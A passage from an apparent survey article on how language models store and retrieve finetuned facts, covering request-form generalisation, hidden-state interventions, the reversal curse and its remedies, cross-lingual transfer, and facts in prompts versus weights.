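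| The city that is the capital of X is… | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is… | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X's capital is… | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

Weak learning is a poor explanation for the gap between 0.0% and 97.7%. On the trained sentence, the two copies' log-probabilities for the correct answer differed by only 0.043 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers extended the second stage of training, on the facts, from 1,200 updates to 4,800, the statement-only copy still scored 0.0% on the list entry in every run.

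What the model learned in the first stage also depended little on whether the capitals were correct. In one variant, the researchers paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital. The model still later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list entry and 72.4% from "The capital of X:". After a first stage about currencies, the scores were 90.0% and 98.7%. The errors may not explain the lower scores, because the text with wrong capitals used only the "Capital of A: B" form and the amounts of text differed.

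The skill was narrow, however. Performance stayed poor on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", neither of which shares a pair of adjacent tokens with any of the five practised forms. It got worse on one ordinary paraphrase, "The city that is the capital of X is". The model had learned to handle endings like the ones it had practised, rather than to recognise a request for a capital in any wording.

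The statement-only copy depended even more on how the prompt ended. Across sixteen forms fixed in advance, its accuracy averaged 2% when only the last token before the answer matched the trained sentence, 42% when two matched, 59% with three and 97% with four. Changing the list entry from "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. The relation word also mattered. The copy scored 89.1% on "The capital in X is" but only 8.5% on "The chief city in X is". Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text at the start of the prompt made almost no difference.

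There is separate evidence that models can learn a format while learning almost no new facts. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on a mix of questions about facts it already knew and facts it didn't. When they updated only the attention layers, the model answered 94.6% of the familiar questions and 1.0% of the new ones. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, it learned to answer both kinds, so format and facts aren't cleanly divided between the two types of layer.

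### The state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. Pythia-410M passes every token through 24 layers. At each layer, a token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. The model computes the next token from the final hidden state of the last token in the prompt. They call the last token's hidden state the context state. The last token is the word "is" in the trained sentence and the colon in the list entry.

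Their first intervention copies this state from one prompt to another:

1. Run "The capital of X is" through the statement-only model and save the context state at layer 4.
2. Run "- Capital of X:" for the same country.
3. At layer 4, overwrite the context state with the saved one and let the remaining layers continue.

Swapping a state from the trained sentence into the list entry raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 96.3%. A random state of the same size restored no accuracy, and neither did overwriting the state of the country's name. The opposite swap, from the list entry into the trained sentence, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

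The saved state supplies something like a signal to retrieve, and the model gets the country from the rest of the prompt. To test whether the state contained the answer itself, the researchers saved it from a prompt about a different country. The model still gave the right capital for the original country 95.1% of the time. States saved from prompts about currencies and populations worked nearly as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%.

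Some of this effect comes only from replacing the final colon with "is". Before the first layer, the context state is just the last token, so overwriting it changes nothing else. At layer 4, a state from "The weather today is" still restored 73.4% of answers. By layer 6, the same state restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about any country restored 70–78%. In these later layers, the useful state seems to reflect a request about some entity as well as the final word.

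Much of what separates a working state from a failing one lies along a single direction. The researchers computed it from prompts that name no real relation:

u = average over X of [h("The value of X is") − h("The value of X:")],

where h is the context state at a given layer. They then added a multiple of u to the context state of a failing prompt. This raised the list entry from 0.0% to 92.1% and "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 98.3%. A direction built from people, in a model trained on birth years, worked almost as well for capitals (91.0%), and one built from countries worked for birth years (96.9%).

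To test whether the context state matters while the model is learning, the researchers intervened only during the second stage. They trained the statement-only model on the usual sentences, but at each answer position they shifted the layer-4 state towards the one that a different, randomly chosen request form would produce, or sometimes made no shift. They calculated the shifts from first-stage facts, so the model never saw a new capital in another form. After training, they tested the model without the shifts. On "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the shifts, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts of the same size.

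A plausible explanation is that ordinary training ties the answer to the narrow range of states that the trained sentence produces, and the shifts widen that range. Training on five forms may also widen it, in a different way. In the five-form model, the context states of the list entry and the trained sentence stayed similar through the later layers, but in the statement-only model they became less similar.

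How far this carries over to larger models is uncertain. The largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion weights, and the facts came in short, uniform sentences. Models also differ in their earlier exposure to formats. After statement-only training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list entries, while Pythia-1.4B, a model of about the same size, answered 4.0%. A commercial chatbot has been trained on vast numbers of lists, forms and questions, so it probably won't fail just because a prompt uses a colon. It could still fail when a request takes a form that is rare in its training text.

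### Varied restatement as a remedy

When a model can recite a fact but not use it, developers usually train it on many restatements of that fact. This practice also matters for implanting beliefs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) provided the best-known evidence that restating facts helps in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

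When the models saw one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, they learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Different wording without shuffling gave 41%. Five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%, so sentence order mattered at least as much as vocabulary. Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%.

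Allen-Zhu and Li showed why order matters by using probes to read a person's employer from the model's hidden states at successive points in the biography. When the model had trained on a single biography per person, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person. A question that gives only the name lacks most of that cue. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

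A model can learn to answer questions about a fact that was never restated in training, if it sees similar facts restated. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and finetuned the model on questions about only this group. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about that group hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the varied examples had to resemble the original biographies.

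Jang and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the forms for only some of the new capitals. Writing 5% of the capitals in the five request forms raised list retrieval of the others from 0.0% to 38.1%, and writing 20% that way raised it to 74.4%. Writing 5% as declarative paraphrases, such as "X's capital is Y", raised it to only 0.3%. Training a model on a hundred paraphrases that are all full sentences may therefore do little to improve its answers for someone who fills in a form.

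The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the models answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. Training on the same kind of questions afterward had barely helped. The models had to learn what people would ask about the facts while they were still learning the facts.

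### When the answer is in the wrong layer

Rewording a question leaves the cue and the answer unchanged, but some questions also require reasoning to get from one to the other. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this with facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before finetuning, their six models answered at most 6% of a sample of the questions. They finetuned each model on 1,000 facts, with one question per fact, and then asked two kinds of new question.

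An intersection question asks what two trained facts have in common. For example, the model learns in separate questions that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries propiolactone, and is then asked which protein carries both. This is close to a rewording, since the model already learned ALB as the answer for each drug. A chaining question, such as which drug targets the proteins found in embryos, requires the model to use one fact to get to the next.

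The models recalled 99–100% of the biomedical facts they had learned. They answered 77–87% of the intersection questions but only 8–18% of the chaining questions. Larger models did little better. Separate runs, each on the facts behind a single question, also showed a delay between memorising the facts and answering the chaining question. With a light finetuning method, the models memorised the facts after about ten passes. About a third could answer the chaining question by the end, and those that came to answer it reliably needed another five or six passes.

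Dai and colleagues suspected that the facts were in the model but in the wrong layers. They took the hidden state of the first entity in the question at one layer, wrote it into another layer and let the model continue. They counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. This raised chaining accuracy to 32–54% and intersection accuracy to 92–99%. The model had already computed everything in the moved state, so it had failed partly because that information wasn't in the layers that needed it.

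These figures are an upper limit, because testing every pair of layers gives a 36-layer model more than a thousand attempts at each question. As a control, the researchers inserted the state from an unrelated question. In the 36-layer model, this raised chaining from 11.4% to 18.4%, compared with 54.2% for the correct state. The control tried each layer only once, so it doesn't fully account for the extra attempts.

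They also suggest that training stops short because the loss is close to zero once the model answers the trained questions correctly, so nothing pushes the fact into the middle layers that would use it. So they added a second term to the loss that pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a deeper one. Chaining accuracy roughly doubled in two Qwen models, from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7%, and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models. Memorisation hardly changed. The gain was consistent across runs, which supports the explanation, but the models still got over 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

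### From one language to another

Translation is an extreme kind of rewording because it changes every word of a request but keeps the meaning. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes models that answer the same factual question differently depending on the language of the prompt. Even when a model's answers agree across languages, the fact may not have transferred from one to another. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had often stored the same fact separately for each language.

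In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and continued its training on Persian. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. To keep the model from learning a second copy of these facts in Persian, they deleted every sentence from the Persian text that mentioned the subject of any of the facts. The model chose each answer from five plausible candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

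After training on Persian text with the test facts removed, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. The English model scored 27.5% before any training on Persian, and a model trained on the full Persian text scored 59.7%, so some knowledge transferred, but most didn't. Deleting a similar amount of text at random, while keeping all sentences about the test facts, left the score at 61.6%, so the missing facts caused the drop. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer gave 48.9%, probably because neighbouring sentences still revealed the fact.

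Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Scores for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions were little better than in the model without Persian, while scores for those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46–51%. Facts about Persian figures, who are rare in English text, transferred at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for globally known subjects. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, Persian figures scored higher than globally known subjects, at 55.2% compared with 48.7%, because a model can pick an Iranian city for a Persian name without knowing anything about the person.

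This test is severe because Persian has its own script, and after the deletions the model had never seen "Einstein" written in it. The model might have kept the fact but failed to recognise the name. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences that gave no facts, the score fell to 35.6%. This suggests that the name was not the main obstacle, although the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered the score. The result also comes from only one small model and one pair of languages, and transfer might be better between languages that share a script.

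### Paraphrase and integration

Success on paraphrases is weak evidence of integration, because every paraphrase goes from the same cue to the same answer. In an access table like Elga and Rayo's, training on request forms merges the rows for different ways of asking for a country's capital, but it adds no row for naming the country from its capital or for using the capital in a plan. A first training stage full of false capitals produced much of the same benefit, so the benefit can't depend on the model having a better-connected picture of the world. Dai and colleagues' models likewise answered most intersection questions but failed most chaining questions about facts they had learned equally well.

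Failure on paraphrases is more informative once the model has practised the request form on other facts. Such practice repaired retrieval through the list entry in Jang and colleagues' study, which suggests that the model had stored the facts but could not access them. It did almost nothing in Allen-Zhu and Li's study when the model had seen only one biography of each person. That model had linked the facts to the wrong cue, so a better prompt that gave only the person's name would probably not have helped.

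## Transfer to the reverse direction

The rewordings mostly kept the original cue and answer, whereas a reversed question swaps them. Someone who knows that dovamine treats karsil venom would find "What does dovamine treat?" and "What treats karsil venom?" about equally easy, but language models often score zero on reversed questions.

### The 2023 experiments

A model trained on "A is B" doesn't produce A when given B, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Their first experiment used two groups of 30 invented celebrities. For one group, the training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For the other, they put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order, and the test prompts used new wordings.

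When the prompts reversed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 0.1% for description-first facts and from 50.0% to 0.0% for name-first facts. The log-probabilities of the correct name and a random name did not differ significantly in any of the 12 runs, which covered four model sizes. The correct name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of the runs, but this probably means little because all the runs used the same few facts.

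The researchers also tried several ways to help the models transfer facts to the reverse direction, but none worked. They added a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate sentences, so that the models could learn that facts tend to come in both. They also varied the training settings, switched to a Llama model, rewrote the facts as questions and answers, and made the dataset more than ten times larger.

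The second experiment used real people and no finetuning. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data. OpenAI might also have trained it not to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. In a post about the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues said GPT-4 sometimes succeeded on their best-known example, Tom Cruise and his mother, when they changed the prompt. They expected it to fail reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's.

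The third experiment varied the order of question and answer in instructions. One set of training texts had the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other had the form "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". Each set covered 1,100 questions, such as one about a favourite childhood book, and for 1,000 of them the training text also showed the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, Llama models gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% if it had put the answer first. The curse therefore affects how models follow instructions as well as what they can recall about people.

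Two other groups, both discussed by Berglund and colleagues, found the same asymmetry at about the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li, in a companion to their study of biographies, trained models from scratch and found that they failed completely in the reverse direction, so the cause can't be peculiar to finetuning. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given example. Examples in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than examples in the reverse order, including in translation. Their estimates depend on a series of approximations and their models are private, but they studied ordinary pretraining, which isn't possible with invented facts.

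### Newer models

Newer models still fail the original test. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) finetuned the reasoning-oriented model Qwen-3.5-4B on parent-child pairs presented in one order. The model correctly answered 99–100% of the questions in that order and 1–3% in the reverse order.

The gap is now much smaller for facts learned in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed it. When the model reasoned in writing first, the difference fell from nine points to two. Twelve of the 13 models they tested did worse in reverse. But other pages may well state the same fact in the opposite order to the article, so the small gap doesn't show that GPT-5 has learned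 to reverse facts.

The gap between direct and reversed questions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues made the questions multiple-choice. Reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open-ended and four-option multiple-choice questions. For name-first facts, the models wrote the right name for a description less than 4% of the time, but chose it from the four options 65–78% of the time. For description-first facts, they wrote the right name 85–94% of the time, but chose it only 22–31% of the time, no better than chance.

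Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began 70–100% of those facts with a name, whatever order the training text had used. Given a list of names, a model can recall the description for each one. This is the trained direction for facts whose training text put the name first, and the untrained direction for the rest. On this account, a model trained on name-first facts can answer a reversed question using only the link from name to description. The multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence that models store facts in both directions.

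### Why next-token training works in one direction

A very simple language model is a table of scores, with a row for each cue and a column for each possible next word. To turn a row into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the vocabulary consists of two venoms, *karsil* and *velda*, and two antidotes, *dovamine* and *prexol*. All the scores start at zero, so each of the four words has a probability of 0.25 after every cue.

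Now train the model on the two-word text "karsil dovamine". The loss is

L = −log P(karsil | start) − log P(dovamine | karsil).

The first term makes *karsil* more likely to open a text, and the second makes *dovamine* more likely to follow it. No term contains P(karsil | dovamine). Each update raises the score of the word that came next by η(1 − p), where p is that word's probability. It lowers the score of every other word in the same row by η times that word's probability. With η = 1, the first update adds 0.75 to the score of *dovamine* in the *karsil* row and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other three scores.

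| Updates | *dovamine* after *karsil* | *karsil* after *dovamine* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The *dovamine* row never changes, because *dovamine* never serves as a cue. If the text continued, that row would change too, but training would raise the probability of whatever word came next. Jeon and colleagues prove more generally that, for a two-word text, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, however long training lasts.

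Someone reasoning about venoms would behave differently, because Bayes' rule ties the two directions together:

P(karsil | dovamine) = P(dovamine | karsil) × P(karsil) / P(dovamine).

Suppose a doctor thinks karsil and velda venom are equally common and has no idea which antidote treats which. She then learns that the antidote to karsil venom is dovamine with probability 0.9, and learns nothing about velda venom. If she hears that a patient needed dovamine, her probability that the venom was karsil is now 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.64. Learning the forward fact necessarily raised this probability from 0.5.

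The table assigns probabilities to texts, and "karsil dovamine" and "dovamine karsil" are different texts, so it can give them any two probabilities without breaking Bayes' rule. The rule would connect them only if the model treated both as reports of the same fact, which the loss doesn't require.

A real transformer differs from the table in several ways. The same weights process every word, so training in one direction could help or hurt the other. Names span several tokens, and the words between them state the relation. A model might also learn to reverse facts during pretraining, since people often state a fact both ways. The table therefore explains why reversal doesn't come automatically, but doesn't prove it impossible. The evidence that large models behave like the table in this respect comes from experiments, chiefly the flat log-probabilities.

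The theory extends slightly beyond the table. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer whose scores are the product of two trained matrices, so changing one score usually changes others. Under the paper's assumptions, training on forward facts still leads to a solution that gives the correct reverse answer exactly the same score as the wrong names of the same kind.

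A model might also fail because it doesn't know how the two relations correspond, for example that if B is the son of a man A, then A is B's father. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on thousands of invented families, stating each relationship both ways. For 500 more families, they gave only one statement, such as "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, and accuracy on such questions reached over 95%. Accuracy was far lower when a question put B before A. The drop was about as large for relations such as friendship, which are their own inverse, so the model has no separate inverse to learn. Word order was therefore the main obstacle, at least in these models. Most of the results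 come from single runs on template text.

### Training on both orders

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the reverse direction too. Zhu and colleagues did this for the jobs of the family members in their data, training on sentences such as "chef is the job of A" alongside "A's job is chef". Accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

Training on reversed text requires someone to write a second sentence for every fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, note that it can also distort the language statistics a model learns. And it doesn't seem to teach reversal as a general skill. In their experiments, most training facts appeared in both directions, but models trained on next-token prediction still scored close to 0% at reversing the facts that appeared in only one.

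### Masking

Another remedy is masked language modelling, in which the training program hides some words in a sentence and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. If the program hides *karsil* in "karsil venom: dovamine", the loss then includes a term for *karsil* given *dovamine*.

A next-token model can get a similar signal from a change to its training text. Each training example has a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then a separator, then the full sentence. Only the full sentence counts toward the loss. The model can use *dovamine* in the first copy to predict *karsil* at the start of the second. At test time, the model gets an ordinary prompt with no hidden words.

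Coda-Forno and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary next-token training on facts whose reverse was missing from the training text. They call the first entity in a fact the source, and reversed questions ask for this entity. The scores below are the percentages of reversed questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Masked language model | Next-token model with masked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
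|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols ("A > B") | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero throughout. On a fourth benchmark, a hierarchy of nonsense categories, both kinds of masking again did better. The scores don't show which kind of masking works better on language, because the two models differed in size and had quite different pretraining. The masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the next-token model was Gemma-3, with 4 billion.

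The most informative runs are in the last column, where the program still hid the relation and the second entity but never the source. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks. The model therefore has to be trained to predict what the reversed question will ask for, since reading the words on both sides of a gap is not enough by itself.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which parts of the simple symbol facts they hid. With the masked copy, hiding the source at least some of the time always gave some success in reverse. The masked language model succeeded reliably only when they sometimes hid the source and sometimes the second entity.

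They then trained a masked model on forward facts without ever hiding the second entity, and asked it to complete those facts. The model had read that entity in every training example and used it to predict the rest, yet it named the entity 0% of the time. Masked training therefore has the same limitation as next-token training. The model learns to predict the hidden part of a fact from the visible part, but not the reverse.

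### Diffusion models

*DiffER* (2026) points out that researchers had explained the reversal curse almost entirely from next-token models. It was therefore unclear whether the failure was a general limit on how networks learn relations or a result of next-token training. Masked diffusion models help settle the question. They learn by filling in hidden words, and they can generate whole texts by starting from a blank sequence and filling it in over several steps.

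Jeon and colleagues finetuned two diffusion models and three next-token models on facts stated in a single order. The T-REx column uses facts about entities, and the other two use parent-child pairs. All scores are percentages.

| Model | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reverse | Parent to child, reverse | Child to parent, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
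| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Dream's weaker result on T-REx may be a trace of its origin, since its developers built it from a next-token model.

Jeon and colleagues think the usual explanation, that hiding words trains the model in both directions, is incomplete. Training on "[hidden] is B" teaches the model to recover A when B comes after it, but in the reversed question, "B is [hidden]", B comes before it. The training objective doesn't guarantee that what the model learns from one order will work with the other.

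Their answer comes from a one-layer model, in which a visible word B at position j adds

α_ij × Y_AB

to the score for answer A at the hidden position i. The number Y_AB is how strongly B counts as evidence for A. The number α_ij is how much attention the hidden position pays to position j. Many current models use position only to calculate attention, so Y_AB is the same wherever the two words stand. Training with the clue on the right raises Y_AB, and the reversed question then draws on the same number, provided that the hidden position still attends to the clue.

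To test this, the researchers compared three ways of representing position in one-layer models. With sequences of ten tokens, all three versions got at least 98% right in the trained layout. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position affected the stored evidence as well as attention. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which changes attention by a fixed amount for each distance. A one-layer next-token model scored 0%. The ordering matches the theory well, although the proofs cover only one layer. In LLaDA, the researchers could confirm only related signs, such as a steady rise in the probability of the correct reverse answer during training in one order.

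This account also implies that diffusion models learn the link from B to A directly, whenever masked training hides A and leaves B visible, rather than deriving it from the link from A to B. They then transfer that link from one word order to another.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues tried to get next-token models to reverse facts without training on the reversed versions. They added seemingly uninformative sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge.

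A simplified example with one couple shows why this could help. The training text says that Alice's husband is Bob, and the table below shows a model's scores.

| | Cue: Alice | Cue: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 (identity) | x (reverse) |
| Answer: Bob | 1 (forward) | 1 (identity) |

In the one-layer transformer they analyse, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Minimising this measure of a matrix's size favours rows that are multiples of one another. For a two-by-two matrix, the norm is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of the squared entries and D is the determinant. If x = 0, the norm is √(3 + 2), or about 2.24. If x = 1, it is √4, or 2. The solution with the smaller norm therefore includes the reverse link, although no training sentence stated it. Without the identity sentences, only the forward score has to be 1, and the solution with the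 smallest norm leaves the others at zero.

In a pretrained model with about a billion weights, the plain version failed completely. The researchers had to rephrase the identity as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. With 100 invented couples, accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" then rose from zero to about 50%, and pairs of parents and children gave a similar result. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the model had learned to copy the name after "wife of", answering, for example, that the wife of Bob is Bob.

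The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

Still, this remedy is the most interesting one for the question of integration. Alice is a prediction target in the added sentences, as the masking experiments would suggest, but the cue is "Alice's husband", never "Bob". To answer the test question, the model has to connect the two descriptions of the same man. It did so half of the time in a small experiment with short names.

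### When the reverse doesn't follow

One objection to the reversal curse is that models are right not to infer "B is A" from "A is B". "A karsil is a snake" doesn't imply that a snake is a karsil, and a model that reversed every sentence would produce many false statements. Jeon and colleagues accept that "B is A" is a misleading shorthand. If a relation R links A to B, a fair test is to question the model about B using the inverse relation, R⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of".

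The objection is partly valid for the experiment on real celebrities, because a parent may have several children and the model may reasonably name a different one. But it does little to weaken the main results. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit one person, so each has only one correct name. Calderon and colleagues discarded questions with more than one answer, and the gap remained.

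Remedies should restore valid reversals without producing invalid ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for invalid reversals by training the masked model on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then asking it to fill the gap in "glon are more dangerous than ___". A loose association between the two words would have produced *femp*, but the model never gave that answer. It had learned to link *femp* with *glon* only under the right relation. The near-perfect reversal in the one-layer ALiBi model can't show whether that model makes the same distinction, because its training sequences contained no relation words.

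### One record or two

As with Kahana's word pairs, a model that answers in both directions may store each fact as one two-way record or as two separate one-way records. Average scores can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, so Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internals of the models that masking had enabled to answer in both directions.

The researchers first compared the models' internal states just before the answer, using cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions. If a model used one record for a fact and its reverse, the state for "karsil's antidote is…" might be closer to the state for "dovamine treats…" than to the state for an unrelated fact. Averaged over 20 facts, the two states remained far apart. In the masked language model, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

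Two states can be far apart and still be related in a regular way, for example if every reversal shifts the state by a similar amount. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from differences between separate facts. In the next-token model with masked copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

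These tests are only suggestive. The classifier can detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated mapping between the two directions could exist. The tests also give conflicting results about how the models organise their facts. Measured by distance, facts with the same source cluster more strongly in the next-token model, but the classifier results suggest that the masked language model is the one organised by source. The states were also measured just before the answer, when one is about to produce *dovamine* and the other *karsil*, so they should differ even if both came from the same record.

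The training experiments are better evidence that the model stores a separate record for each direction. Its accuracy was zero in the reverse direction unless it had practised predicting the source, and zero in the forward direction unless it had practised predicting the second entity. These results are hard to reconcile with a single record that the model could use in both directions.

Whether separate storage matters depends on what integration requires. In an appendix, Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that the masked model does generalise in its behaviour, and that the debate over separate storage may be about implementation. On Elga and Rayo's access tables, the model would likewise count as having access to the fact in both directions.

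Changing the fact would show whether the model holds one record or two. Suppose doctors discover that prexol, not dovamine, treats karsil venom, and a developer trains the model on the correction in one direction. If the model has a single record, its answer to the reversed question would change too, but if it has two, it would name prexol as the antidote to karsil venom and still say that dovamine treats it. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Meng and colleagues in which edits to ordinary next-token models changed only one direction. Repeating the test on models trained with masking or an identity bridge would show whether those remedies connect the two directions or only teach the model each one separately.

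## Why facts in the prompt are used more flexibly than facts in the weights

After training on the sentence "The antidote to karsil venom is dovamine", a model may be unable to answer what dovamine treats. The same model can usually answer correctly when the sentence is in the prompt. Since the model can do the reasoning, its failure after training must come from what training stored in the weights or from how the model retrieves it.

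Models don't always answer better from facts in the prompt than from facts in the weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 30 facts from a standard dataset for knowledge editing. The model scored 83% with the fact in its prompt. After twenty passes of training, it scored 100% in the trained wording but only 50% in a new one. The same paper tested whether training on a long document could make up for cutting most of it from the prompt. On texts from the US Supreme Court, the cut lowered the score by 25 percentage points, and training recovered none of that loss.

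### The same data, learned in two ways

A prompt that contains only the relevant sentence has an extra advantage, because it shows the model which fact to use. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reduced this advantage by putting the entire training set in the prompt. For the largest sets they used a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts made the model less accurate. They also finetuned the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on each set. In both cases they checked which of several candidate answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the candidates.

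They used Berglund and colleagues' dataset of invented celebrities and three datasets of their own, written in nonsense words so that pretraining couldn't help. One had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples. Another had 69 syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. The largest had 2,200 short encyclopaedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged in a hierarchy copied from the real world. If the articles say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model should infer that gruds are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals.

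| Test | After finetuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Worse than with the prompt | Somewhat better |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy, reversed | Above chance | Substantially better |
| Hierarchy, category known only by its parent | Poor | Hardly better |

The near-zero score on celebrities is below the 25% that guessing among four candidates would give. The finetuned model always picked names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. Finetuning had therefore created a bias that would hide any weak link between the description and the right name.

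Finetuning did generalise in some cases. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more likely just because the words are associated. This shortcut fails for most kinds of syllogism, for example when "some" replaces "all". In the hierarchy, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may produce "eagles are a type of bird" with help from related sentences, such as "eagles have wings". A model can therefore pass a reversal test on a fact with many related facts but fail on an isolated one, although it may have passed by association rather than by reversing the fact.

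The prompt's advantage also depends on how well the model handles long prompts. On some hierarchy tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the data in its prompt than after finetuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, even the larger model became much less accurate with the data in its prompt. On an invented procedure for rewriting formulas, putting examples in the prompt worked better when there were few of them, but only finetuning improved steadily as their number grew.

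### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

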